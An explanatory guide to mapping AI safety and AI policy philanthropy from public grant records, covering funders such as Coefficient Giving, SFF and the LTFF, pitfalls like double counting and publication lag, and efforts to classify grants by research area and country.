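# Using public grant databases to map AI safety and AI policy funding

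## What the public grant records contain

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Philanthropists pay for much of that work, and several of the largest publish lists of their grants online. Each entry, or grant record, usually gives the recipient, amount, date and a short description of the grant's purpose. Donors use the lists to check how much an organization has already raised and who else backs it. Applicants use them to learn what a funder has paid for before. Weinberg and Austin (2023), in *OpenBook*, gave both uses as reasons for building a site that searches about 4,000 grants. Writers on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites where many people in the field post, add up the grants to estimate how much the field spends and on what. Journalists and critics search the records for signs of influence. InfluenceWatch,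 a conservative site that profiles nonprofits, labels the field's largest funder "left-of-center".

That funder is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. By its own count, Coefficient Giving has made more than 6,000 grants worth over $8 billion since 2014, most of them for causes unrelated to AI.

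### One record, field by field

In March 2025 Open Philanthropy made a grant to the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a British charity that runs a research centre for people working on AI safety. The grant's public record, *London Initiative for Safe AI* (Open Philanthropy, 2025), is typical of the thousands that analysts use.

**Title.** One example is "London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)", which gives the recipient, then the purpose, then a year to distinguish this grant from an earlier one for general support. "General support" means that LISA may spend the money on anything it does, so the title doesn't show how much went on desks and how much on research.

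The **organization** field gives the recipient of the money. LISA does its own work, but many recipients are host organizations, which receive and administer a grant for a programme run under another name. For example, Open Philanthropy listed $250,000 for a "Harvard AI Safety Office" under the Centre for Effective Altruism, so a search for "Harvard" in the organization field would miss it.

Funders assign each grant's **focus area** using their own categories. LISA works entirely on AI safety, but Open Philanthropy filed its grant to LISA under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building" rather than "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Capacity building covers training, fellowships, events and recruitment, as opposed to research or policy work itself. The grant for the Harvard office, which sounds like a similar project, is under the AI heading. Anyone who filters on that heading alone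 will miss the LISA grant.

**Amount.** The field shows $1,647,005 for a grant of £1,268,000, which Open Philanthropy converted at about $1.30 to the pound. It converted two other grants to LISA at roughly $1.31 and $1.28. These differences are small, but they mean that exchange rates account for part of any change in the dollar column. More importantly, the field gives the total award without splitting it by year. One of those other LISA grants, for a coworking space, covered two years but is listed as a single amount.

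The **award date** is the month and year of the decision to make the grant. The entry goes online later, so recent totals look too low.

The grant's purpose text is one paragraph that says what LISA is, mentions an earlier grant in July 2024 and repeats the focus area, but doesn't give the reasons for the decision. Open Philanthropy used to publish a detailed write-up of most grants, but a September 2016 update to its *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant* ended that default. The text also says that Open Philanthropy "recommended" the grant. The word is literal, because Open Philanthropy gave advice and, for most of its history, Good Ventures was the main source of the money.

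Funders also edit old records. The clearest examples are in Longterm Wiki, a reference site that copies grant records into its own tables. Its page *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers* notes that Open Philanthropy changed the amount after $700 was returned in September 2020. Another page, *AI Safety Support*, has a headline amount of $444,000, but the text below it describes three grants totalling $408,971, and a note states that the amount changed in September 2025. Two people could report different amounts for that record if they copied it a year apart or used different parts of the page.

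The old central listing had five columns: title, organization, focus area, amount and date. It had no columns for country, research agenda or money actually paid out. An analyst who wanted spending by country had to look up each recipient. Without a research agenda column, only the title could distinguish a project on the inner workings of language models from one on forecasting.

### What each funder publishes

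Coefficient Giving's lists are the biggest and fairly complete. *Our Process for Publishing Grants* reports that they cover the "vast majority" of grants, usually within a few months, with some similar grants grouped into one entry. An older Open Philanthropy policy page, *Our process for publishing grant pages*, gives more detail about the exceptions. Some grantees live under governments that target charity workers, some ask for privacy, and others work on contentious political issues, where publicity could help their opponents prepare. The last exception matters for research on AI policy because it removes political grants in particular.

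The missing grants can be very large. In July 2026 Coefficient announced $160 million for the AI safety organization Resolution, which Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes as Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that this grant and one of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, were still absent from the public lists on November 1. Coefficient's main AI list showed $240.6 million for 2026 at that point, so the Resolution grant alone would have raised that total by two thirds.

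The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs grant rounds financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and publishes each round's recommendations with names and amounts. In 2025 it recommended $34.33 million across 88 grants. Its main 2026 round came to $63.13 million across 115 grants. Moskovitz joined that round as a second funder and supplied $29.03 million. These figures are recommendations, which SFF sometimes changes after publishing them. In October 2026 it withdrew one days after announcing it, and within about two weeks it had cut the round's total by $1.4 million.

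The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants, often to individuals, with money that came partly from larger funders. Its managers used to publish reports explaining their decisions. EA Funds, which ran the fund, found these too time-consuming and replaced them with a database listing each grant's fund, grantee, amount and project summary. The database is incomplete. Manifund counted 700 LTFF grants in it, worth $30.6 million, while EA Funds' payout chart showed 823, worth $35.5 million. In August 2026 EA Funds announced that it was closing the LTFF and opening a Transformative AI Fund in its place.

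Manifund, which compiles the Bulletin, is also a funding platform, and its own records give the most information about why grants were made. It gives budgets to "regrantors", people who choose grants on their own judgement, and lists each grant with the regrantor's name and often a comment. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows that the AI researcher Neel Nanda gave $200,000 to the research group Forethought, and explains why. Yearly totals from this page can be misleading because its "2025" cycle runs from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Nanda's grant, made in February 2026, therefore counts as 2025.

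The FTX Future Fund also published a list of its grants. The fund collapsed in November 2022 with its parent, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and analysts now use archived copies of its website.

Three other large funders are much harder to follow:

- Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors. It sends the reports of its private funds to those donors only, which, as Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* explains, lets the funds back riskier or confidential projects. For its Frontier AI Fund the one public figure is a count of 18 organizations supported in nine months.
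- Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit formerly called Polaris Ventures, has a grants page and says that it plans to give up to $100 million in 2026. That covers all its causes, including animal welfare, and Manifund could give no count of its AI grants.
- The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". By November 1 it had published no list of them. Press reports that Manifund cites put the foundation's commitments across all causes at $815 million and its actual payments at nearly $200 million, which gives some idea of how far a headline commitment can run ahead of the cash.

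### The scale of giving in 2025

Manifund collects the figures in one table and warns that they are "often best guesses based on public info". The table's footnotes show which are counts and which are guesses. The 2025 rows include Schmidt Sciences, which is the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), a pooled fund for urgent grants.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Basis of the amount |
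|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 232 | Two public fund lists |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | not stated | Post by a staff member |
| SFF | $35M | 88 | Published recommendations |
| Macroscopic | $30M | not stated | EA Forum topic page |
| AISTOF | about $15M | not stated | Estimate |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 27 | Funder's announcement |
| Manifund | $6M | 144 projects | Platform data |
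| LTFF | $1.2M | 20 | EA Funds database |

Coefficient accounts for roughly 70% of the funding in the table, without correcting for the double counting that arises when one funder in the table gives to another. Its $409 million total may overstate its AI funding, because it combines $324.3 million from a fund devoted to AI with $85.0 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, some of which has little to do with AI. The total may also miss some AI funding, because it leaves out any grants Coefficient has not published.

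The figures in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s table also change, so any quotation of them needs a date. A version from the summer of 2026 listed about $400 million from 226 grants for Coefficient and a guess of $3 million for the LTFF. The *Bulletin* noted at the time that the LTFF had posted no grant updates since early 2024. The current LTFF figure of $1.2 million is a count from the fund's database.

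### What the renaming did to the categories

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the organization also launched a new website and turned its programs into funds that outside donors can join. Each fund got its own page and its own set of grants "rather than sharing one centralized database", so a researcher who wants all the grants now has to collect them fund by fund.

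The category "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" was also replaced, by a fund called "Navigating Transformative AI". The capacity-building program, which included LISA's grant, no longer has its own category. Coefficient Giving told EA Forum readers that it had split the program's work between the new AI fund and a Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund, while the staff and what they worked on stayed the same. The new AI category is therefore broader than the old one, and part of the growth between a 2024 total under the old label and a 2026 total under the new one comes from grants being reclassified.

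Old records also carry the new labels. Longterm Wiki's copy of the grant with the disputed amount is tagged "Navigating Transformative AI", but its text still places the grant in "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". The best way to reproduce an analysis from before November 2025 is to find a copy of the data from that time. The new categories are also still changing. Manifund found that the 2025 total for the Opportunities Fund fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million in the two weeks to October 1, 2026, apparently because Coefficient had moved or redated some grants.

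### Tax filings as a second source

American nonprofits file a public yearly return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service. Private foundations file a version called Form 990-PF, which must list every grant they paid during the year with the recipient's name and address, a purpose and an amount. These returns therefore show a location and the money actually paid, two things that the funders' own lists lack. They also cover foundations that publish nothing voluntarily. Inside Philanthropy, a news site about giving, cites the Sergey Brin Family Foundation, which granted more than $500 million in 2022 and has no website.

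The filings, though, often become public only years after the grants. They don't list focus areas, and their descriptions of each grant's purpose tend to be even shorter than those in grant databases. Their reporting years may not match those used elsewhere. For example, Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* on the 2022 form covers July 2022 to June 2023. The filings mostly don't cover foreign funders such as Macroscopic. They also mostly miss money that a donor gives through a donor-advised fund, an account held at another charity, because that charity reports the grant under its own name. Contributions to political candidates appear in election spending records instead.

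### Tools that merge the lists

No single funder's list covers the field, so several people have built sites that combine lists from different funders. The oldest is Vipul Naik's Donations List Website, which records donations from many donors to many causes. Later projects still use its data, and Naik asks the people who run them to warn users that the data are preliminary and not fully vetted.

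The EA Grants Database, which Foerster (2026) announced in *EA Grants Database* on February 8, 2026, is deliberately simpler. It includes only what major funders in effective altruism already publish, and a script refreshes everything in seconds. That makes it easy to maintain, but it has all the same gaps as the funders' data. It can also add errors. Early users noticed that the smallest "grants" were parsing mistakes and that Coefficient's entries stopped in September, and Foerster fixed both problems.

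Longterm Wiki gives each grant a page, with the funder's text copied in and a "Verified" badge if an automated check has passed. It holds about 2,600 of the 6,000 grants that Coefficient says it has made, and nobody has maintained the table since May 2026. Records with the badge can still be inconsistent, as on the page that gives $444,000 at the top and $408,971 in the text.

The most ambitious of these sites is Trace, which Manifund launched in August 2026. Automated programs collect most of its records from about two dozen sources, including Coefficient, SFF, EA Funds, the archived FTX list, Naik's site and Form 990 filings. *Announcing Trace* reported coverage of $2.8 billion across more than 4,500 grants, and by November the site covered $3.5 billion across more than 4,900. Manifund says that AI assigns most of the cause labels and may get them wrong. Where a funder reports little, Trace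 adds an estimate and labels it as one. For example, it shows $47 million in total giving for AISTOF, of which only 9% comes from itemized grants.

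## How grant records are added up, and how the totals go wrong

To estimate yearly funding for AI safety, an analyst downloads each funder's list, picks out the AI safety grants, assigns each grant to a year, removes money that one funder passed to another, and adds up the rest. McAleese (2023) did this for the main funders in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which many later posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong link to. McAleese added the 2024 grants in January 2025, but most of the text still describes 2023. The post is useful to follow because McAleese explains most of the choices behind the numbers, and some of those choices shift a year's total by millions of dollars.

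### Downloading and filtering

Sometimes the downloadable file is incomplete. Vasco Grilo, on a paid work trial at the research group Epoch, set out to analyse every Open Philanthropy grant in the focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". The website showed 107 grants, but the downloadable file of the same database had 3. Grilo trusted the website. A gap that size is hard to miss, but if the file had contained 95 of the 107 grants, an analyst could easily have used it without noticing.

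The filter depends on what counts as AI safety. McAleese counts research aimed at reducing risks from advanced AI, especially existential risks, meaning those that threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. That leaves out work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and jobs. One commenter wanted an even narrower definition, using "AI safety" for a branch of research and development and "AI risk mitigation" for everything else, including activism and policy. That definition would probably exclude a June 2025 grant to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists under the AI heading.

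A filter on the AI heading also misses some grants, such as the one to LISA. Good Ventures listed a much larger grant, $25,649,888 in June 2025 to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, under "Global Catastrophic Risks". The LTFF doesn't label grants by cause, so McAleese estimated that about two thirds of its grants were for AI safety. He therefore counted about $4.3 million of its $6.67 million in 2023 grants as AI safety funding.

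### Assigning grants to years

In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. An analyst who uses the award date counts $11 million in 2021 and nothing in the next four years. Spreading the grant evenly gives $2.2 million in each of the five years. The first method measures what funders committed, and the second is closer to what the recipient could spend each year. McAleese used award dates, and attributes the year-to-year fluctuation in Open Philanthropy's bars to grants like this one.

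The grants have since become larger. Kairos, an organization that supports AI safety training and new projects, announced in 2026 that it had raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. If the full amount is counted on the award date, that one grant is larger than McAleese's $46 million total for Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending in 2023.

Dividing a grant across the years it covers requires knowing how long it lasts. The amount column doesn't show this, but the old purpose texts often did. Open Philanthropy described one award to the Canadian research institute Mila as "$2,000,000 over two years", and another entry as two grants totalling $580,236 over two years to Good Ancestors, an Australian policy group. Counting that second entry as one grant makes the average grant look larger than it was. Coefficient Giving stopped producing pages with these summaries for most grants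 in mid-2025, so the length of later grants is harder to find.

### Removing transfers between funders

The LTFF granted $6.67 million in 2023 and received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Open Philanthropy lists the $3.1 million as a grant to the fund. If the fund spent it within the year, the same money is also part of the $6.67 million. Adding the two figures gives $9.77 million, but the projects the fund supported received only $6.67 million.

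McAleese fixed this by deleting Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF from the data. Deleting the LTFF's own grants instead would also have wrongly removed about $3.6 million that came from other donors. Rubens (2025), in *Historical EA funding data*, suspected that an earlier forum analysis made a similar error by dropping every grant by the charity evaluator GiveWell that had Open Philanthropy among its donors, including grants that others had partly funded.

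Even when analysts delete the right record, they can count money in the wrong year, because a fund may receive a grant in December and spend it the following spring. They also need to check that their data included the transfer before they subtract it. If the large funder filed it under a heading that the filter excluded, subtracting it makes the total too low.

Some transfers are harder to spot. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. McAleese described the programme separately and left it out of the main chart, but a reader who adds it to the chart's total may count that $5 million twice. Good Ventures also gave $20 million over four years to a fund for reducing lead exposure, which Open Philanthropy managed. Open Philanthropy treated the fund as a grantee and listed the fund's own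 grants on a separate website, so anyone who merges that list with Open Philanthropy's has to remove the overlap.

### The totals, then and now

After these steps, McAleese got the following figures for AI safety. The all-years column starts in 2017 for Open Philanthropy and the LTFF and in 2019 for SFF.

| Funder | 2023 | All years | Median grant | Mean grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $46M | $336M | $257,000 | $1.67M |
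| SFF | $30M | $53M | $100,000 | $274,000 |
| LTFF | $4.3M | about $10M | $25,000 | not given |

McAleese also estimated that the FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million between February and August 2022, but warned that this figure is too high if many of the grants were never paid.

Open Philanthropy's mean grant is $1.67 million, six and a half times its median of $257,000, because a few very large grants pull up the mean and barely affect the median. Nine grants of $257,000 and one of $14.4 million, for example, would have the same mean and median. When Grilo tested the sizes of the 107 grants, they were consistent with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the amounts form a bell curve, and clearly not with a normal one. If McAleese's larger set has that shape too, only about one Open Philanthropy grant in six was as large as the mean. The median is therefore more useful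 to an applicant deciding how much to ask for, but estimating a total requires the mean. At $1.67 million each, $336 million is about 200 grants, and multiplying 200 by the median would give only about $51 million.

Manifund counted $409 million from Coefficient for 2025 alone, more than McAleese found for all of Open Philanthropy's years. The $409 million includes the fund for catastrophic risks in general, so it would be wrong to say that AI safety funding from this source grew ninefold in two years. Without that fund, the ratio is about seven, and even the AI fund took over part of the old capacity-building program, as *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (Gertler, 2025) explains. Funding clearly grew a lot, but these two totals can't be used to calculate exactly how much.

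SFF's totals are easier to compare. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (JuanGarcia, 2025) puts its AI grants at about $29 million, roughly the same as McAleese's figure for 2023, but McAleese's figure also includes Lightspeed Grants, another programme funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn.

The final addition can go wrong too. One reader condensed McAleese's findings and some other sources into a table that totaled $169 million. Another reader pointed out that the total should be $189 million, and the first reader corrected it.

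### Grants that are not in the lists yet

When EA Funds launched its database, it hoped to add entries soon after making payouts. In December 2023, a forum user named Ricardo charted the data and found very few grants for that year, and none from the Global Health and Development Fund.

Ricardo suspected a publication lag and checked the grants against other figures. Donations were still coming in, but the combined balance of the four funds had risen only from $6.5 million to $8.6 million over the year. Most of the donated money must therefore have gone out again, and Ricardo guessed that the funds had really granted $15 million to $20 million. EA Funds later updated the records, raising the global health fund's 2023 total from zero to $3.4 million and its 2022 total from $4.8 million to $11 million. The database had still been showing less than half of what that fund gave in 2022 almost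 a year after 2022 ended.

### A decline that went away

The *Historical EA funding data* post had problems with both lag and missing funders. In 2025 Rubens combined the grant databases of Open Philanthropy, GiveWell, EA Funds and SFF, added summary figures from Animal Charity Evaluators, removed duplicates and adjusted for inflation. Because the year wasn't over, Rubens estimated how complete each list was and scaled it up to a full year. GiveWell's list looked complete to the end of June, so Rubens doubled its total for the first half of the year. The resulting chart seemed to show a "steady downward trend" in effective altruist grantmaking since 2022, with funding shifting from global health to AI and other long-term causes.

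Rubens already doubted the GiveWell figure, and one commenter pointed out that GiveWell expected to grant $350 million in 2025, about $155 million more than the chart showed. Another wrote that Open Philanthropy's database "may currently be missing as much as half" of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks.

A third mentioned *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem (MCF 2025 memo)* (Moore and Hoeijmakers, 2025), by two staff members of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. The memo surveyed a much wider group of organizations and found that the money those organizations moved grew from about $1.1 billion in 2023 to $1.2 billion in 2024. Much of the growth came from two funders missing from Rubens's chart. Founders Pledge, which works with entrepreneurs, went from $80 million to $140 million, and the Navigation Fund was just starting.

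Rubens raised the Open Philanthropy figures for 2024 and 2025 to allow for unpublished grants, replaced the GiveWell estimate, and added Founders Pledge and Longview. With these changes the decline disappeared, and Rubens withdrew the conclusion. Rubens also warned that the new figures for 2024 and 2025 are "really not comparable with earlier years", which don't have the same additions. The revised chart therefore shows the trend less reliably than the original, although its estimates for 2024 and 2025 are better.

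The claim about the missing half needs some caution because it rests on a commenter's reading of another forum thread, hedged with "may", rather than a count of missing grants. Rubens acted on it, and a gap of that size is believable. On November 1, 2026, the two big grants that Manifund found missing from Coefficient's lists would have nearly doubled the 2026 total on Coefficient's main AI list. Coefficient says it publishes most grants within a few months, so much of any gap in 2025 was probably due to lag rather than secrecy.

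Later news is also consistent with the correction. Moore and Hoeijmakers put Open Philanthropy's giving across all causes at about $650 million in 2024. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, has since said that annual giving passed $1 billion in 2025, according to BusinessDay's *The money is changing. Africa's institutions should be ready for it*. Part of that increase came from new donors. Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, reported directing more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 by the time it was renamed.

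The memo omitted the funder Macroscopic. When a commenter asked why, Moore replied that attempts to contact it had failed. David Althaus of Macroscopic then wrote that the email seemed never to have arrived, and that Macroscopic might give close to $40 million that year.

An earlier estimate of spending on building the effective altruism movement also grew once more donors shared their records. The tracked total rose from $245 million to $290 million, partly because private donors and Longview supplied unpublished figures. The author had originally guessed that the true total, including untracked money, was $250 million to $280 million, so the tracked money alone now exceeded that range. The author then raised the guess to between $300 million and $350 million, and regretted not giving ranges from the start, because people remember precise numbers even after a correction.

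### Reading trends from a few years

Grilo also fitted straight lines to Open Philanthropy's AI grants, in 2020 dollars. The line relating the size of individual grants to their date accounted for only 0.4% of the variation in size (R²).

For yearly totals from 2015 to 2021, the fitted line rose by $9.34 million a year, with an R² of 42%. This fit looks much better, but it uses only seven points. The p-value was 0.11, so if there were no real trend, chance alone would produce a slope at least this steep about one time in nine. The standard error of $4.88 million gives a 90% interval from slightly below zero to about $19 million a year. The data suggest growth but don't establish how fast it was or whether it would last, so they are a poor basis for a forecast.

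The choice of year also affects the slope, because the first and last points have the most influence on a fitted line, and 2021 was the last. Counting only $2.2 million of the CHAI grant in that year, instead of all $11 million, would lower the slope by about $0.9 million a year, or a tenth. McAleese's average annual increase of $13 million, which covers all the funders in the chart, is even more sensitive, because an average of yearly changes depends only on the first and last years. The last year is also usually the least complete.

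### Counting what recipients spend

One commenter on Rubens's post had a more basic objection. Many kinds of funders give to charities that effective altruists support, and the commenter thought it plausible that most of the money comes from funders nobody is counting. Giving by those funders could rise while the counted total falls.

The omissions McAleese lists suggest that this is a serious problem for AI safety too. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, received $665 million in cryptocurrency, about twice what McAleese found for Open Philanthropy over all its years. The British government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023, compared with about $80 million from Open Philanthropy, SFF and the LTFF together that year. Neither figure is in the chart, and neither could simply be added, because receiving money isn't the same as spending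 it. One commenter expected the institute to spend far less than $30 million in 2024.

The alternative is to add up what recipients spend. CHAI's costs would then appear in the years it paid them. Money that passed through the LTFF would count once, at its final recipient, and an unpublished grant would still show up in the recipient's spending.

McAleese roughly estimated safety spending at four AI companies, where there are no grants to count. He multiplied the estimated size of each safety team by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover overheads such as office space and computing. The doubling is a rule of thumb based on two nonprofits whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wages. The estimate was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

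Checking recipients can also show where a funder's list is misleading. Some of Rubens's readers looked at a breakdown in which funding for catastrophic risks other than AI seemed steady. One of them was puzzled because several well-known organizations in the area had shrunk, including ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global disaster. Rubens explained that the breakdown covered only Open Philanthropy's grants.

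A full count would take much more work. The person who did the 2022 analysis that Rubens updated had looked into it, and found recipients' data much harder to get than expected and other people lukewarm about the idea. Many organizations don't publish their yearly expenses, and individuals on small LTFF grants have no public accounts. The analyst would also need a list of all the recipients. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) announced a public database of AI safety projects looking for money, which could help with the list, but the analyst would still have to find out what each project spent.

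## Sorting grants to find gaps, organizations and fellowships

Many readers want to know which kinds of research or which countries get little funding, or which organizations are likely to be hiring. Funding totals don't show this, and funders' lists have no columns for most of it, so analysts add their own. Thomas Barnes spent a few hours doing this in October 2024 for *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, to find out what kinds of technical research Open Philanthropy was funding.

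### Labelling grants by research area

Barnes downloaded Open Philanthropy's list, kept the grants under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" and marked each one as policy or non-policy. He then gave each non-policy grant a research area, such as evaluations (tests of what AI models can do), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) or field building. He relied mostly on the grants' names, and warned that there were "definitely errors". He grouped the areas into five clusters: empirical work, theory, forecasting and evaluating, field building, and other.

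By this count, Open Philanthropy had granted $28 million for technical safety so far in 2024, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Its funding for other technical safety work fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, a drop of 83% in two years. The projection seems to scale ten months of grants up to twelve, since 32% of $28 million is about $9 million, which becomes $10.8 million over a full year. Most of the evaluation grants were connected to a single call for proposals on benchmarks for language models, so the 68% partly reflects the timing of that call's payments.

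Some grants fit more than one category. Open Philanthropy gave ETH Zürich $130,000 for a benchmark of whether AI agents can get past published defences against adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave. An analyst could file this under evaluations or robustness. The choice hardly matters for a grant this small, but it matters for larger ones. In September 2025, the research group FAR.AI got $28,675,000 over three years for "AI Safety Research and Field-building", according to the copy of the record on Longterm Wiki (2026). The title covers two categories, and the grant is about as large as everything Barnes counted for 2024.

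Barnes also divided the grants into "direct" work, meant to improve safety today, and "investment", meant to improve it later through trained people or better information. He found that most of the money went to investment. He counted evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities, as investment, and they received 68% of the 2024 money, so investment had to be the majority that year. Someone who counted them as direct work would get the opposite answer from the same grants. Barnes worried that evaluations would show when dangerous systems had arrived without stopping anyone from building them.

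### The replies, and what Open Philanthropy did next

Max Nadeau of Open Philanthropy replied that $28 million was an underestimate, because some grants weren't published yet, and defended the spending on evaluations. Coefficient Giving, as the funder is now called, later noted in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark it paid for, is now regularly used to test leading models before release.

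Brian Tan pointed out that much of Open Philanthropy's field building was listed under capacity building, as LISA's grant was, so Barnes's filter excluded it.

Missing grants would explain the whole fall since 2022 only if Barnes's count left out about $51 million that Open Philanthropy granted in 2024 for work other than evaluations. That would be a large omission, but Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, puts its 2024 commitments to technical safety, security and field building at $168 million, six times the $28 million Barnes found. That figure covers broader categories and the full year, so it doesn't show how much technical research he missed, only that the funder was spending far more on closely related work than he counted.

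Still, Open Philanthropy came to agree with part of the criticism. In October 2025 it wrote that it had been slow to act on the growing value of technical safety work and was "now playing catch-up". It had already opened a request for proposals in February 2025, planning to spend roughly $40 million over five months across 21 research areas. Some of those areas were types of evaluations, but the list also included interpretability, theory and "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence".

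Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field building in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its grants to Resolution and Redwood Research pay for research on aligning and controlling AI systems, which Barnes had found little of. Anyone who repeated his steps on November 1 would have missed both grants because they were still unpublished.

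### From "little money" to "a gap worth filling"

So Barnes had found a real shortage, even if he overstated its size. But a low number in a table can have other causes. Perhaps few good people applied, or the funder had nobody free to assess them. The funder may have considered the work and decided against it, or someone else may be paying for it.

Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, gave both of the first two explanations. He said a shortage of grantmakers had held the work back for a year or two, and technical ones were hard to hire. Yet when his team looked for grants it was missing, it was "somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready" ones there were. If the funder is short of staff, an outside donor who can judge proposals may find good ones it never got to, but if good proposals are scarce, more money won't help much until somebody starts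 new projects.

According to Coefficient Giving, staff time was still the main limit in September 2026, even though a typical grant by then needed approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute, led by the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, to draw mathematicians into AI safety. It was also trying to create more applicants through a program for people willing to found new organizations.

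It is hard to tell from a table whether a funder deliberately stopped supporting an organization, but funders sometimes say so in a grant's purpose text. Open Philanthropy gave $1,866,559 to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, and called it an "exit grant" that would cover about a year of operations. In a spreadsheet, this looks like any other general support grant with no later grants after it.

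To rule out the last explanation, an analyst has to look at the recipient. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists five principal supporters for 2025. If the $28.7 million grant is part of the $30 million, it could make up as much as 96% of the total, so having five funders doesn't mean the money is spread evenly among them. An analyst who looked only at the smaller funders would miss this grant and wrongly conclude that FAR.AI was short of money.

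Benjamin Todd made a stronger case for gaps in December 2024, because he started from what the main funder wouldn't support. Todd, who had just served as a recommender in an SFF round, estimated that more than half of philanthropic AI safety money came from Good Ventures, which had recently stopped funding several kinds of work. Other groups couldn't or wouldn't take its money. These included political campaigns, which foundations may not fund, and perhaps more than 20 think tanks outside the United States that didn't want to seem influenced by an American organization. Todd guessed that groups in all these categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money, and that they had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good to get funded in the SFF round.

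SFF had planned to give $5 million to $15 million in that round and gave more than $19 million. It also published a list of the organizations that would have received more if it had had another $5 million or $10 million. The "few good applicants" explanation mostly doesn't apply to these groups, since they had applied and SFF's recommenders had assessed them. Todd warned that the list wasn't very reliable, because the recommenders had put less effort into those extra allocations. His own examples included SecureBio, which works on biological risks. It got $250,000, and he would have been happy to see it get $1 million. One reader replied that the post had persuaded them to sell an extra $200,000 of OpenAI shares to donate more.

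Todd's figures were guesses, and he expected donors to cover the most pressing gaps better within a couple of years. But Open Philanthropy largely accepted the reasoning. In 2025, Coefficient Giving told donors that Good Ventures passed up some outstanding opportunities, and that Coefficient Giving could usually recommend grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. The multiple deserves some scepticism, because it appeared without a calculation in an appeal for new donors. It's easier to believe that such opportunities existed, since that is slightly awkward for the funder to admit.

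### Researchers and advocates

Jason Green-Lowe applied similar reasoning to policy. He estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and argued that it should have more advocates than researchers. He thought the field already had a dozen good policy proposals that nobody was turning into legislative language or promoting to Congress. He partly blamed the funders' teams, where he counted four academic-style thinkers for each political advocate.

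Green-Lowe headed the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that had sought money from these funders, so he had an interest in the answer. His count could still be right, but a ratio of three to one doesn't show what the ratio should be. He also counted people rather than dollars, and grant lists are a poor check because Open Philanthropy leaves out some politically sensitive grants. His complaint about procedure is harder to dismiss. He wrote that funders didn't formally score most AI governance applications, so applicants couldn't tell whether a funder had weighed advocacy and found it less useful or was just more comfortable with research.

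Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy made AI policy grants, agreed that the biggest obstacle was a lack of political will, and wanted people who expected disaster to argue for that view loudly. But he thought most concrete progress, such as export controls on chips and the network of government AI safety institutes, had come from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes. He said that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for policy groups to the right of center, but that his team had found only a few good opportunities in years of looking.

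Another forum user replied that Muehlhauser probably never met most of the people who could do such work, partly because of what the funder had chosen to support. This is the main problem with attributing a gap to a lack of applicants. People don't usually start organizations they expect nobody to fund, so a funder that avoids an area for long enough will see few proposals in it. Neither side could settle this from grant records, which don't show rejected applications or projects that nobody proposed.

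### Sorting by country

Nobody seems to have published a table of AI safety grants by country. Manifund's *Trace*, the largest merged database, has pages for grants, funders, recipients and charts, but none for countries. Here are seven entries from Open Philanthropy's list, sorted by country after looking up each recipient.

| Recipient | Country | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ancestors | Australia | $580,236 | Policy advocacy in Australia |
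| Mila | Canada | $2,000,000 | AI safety research |
| Trajectory Labs | Canada | $250,087 | Office space and events in Toronto |
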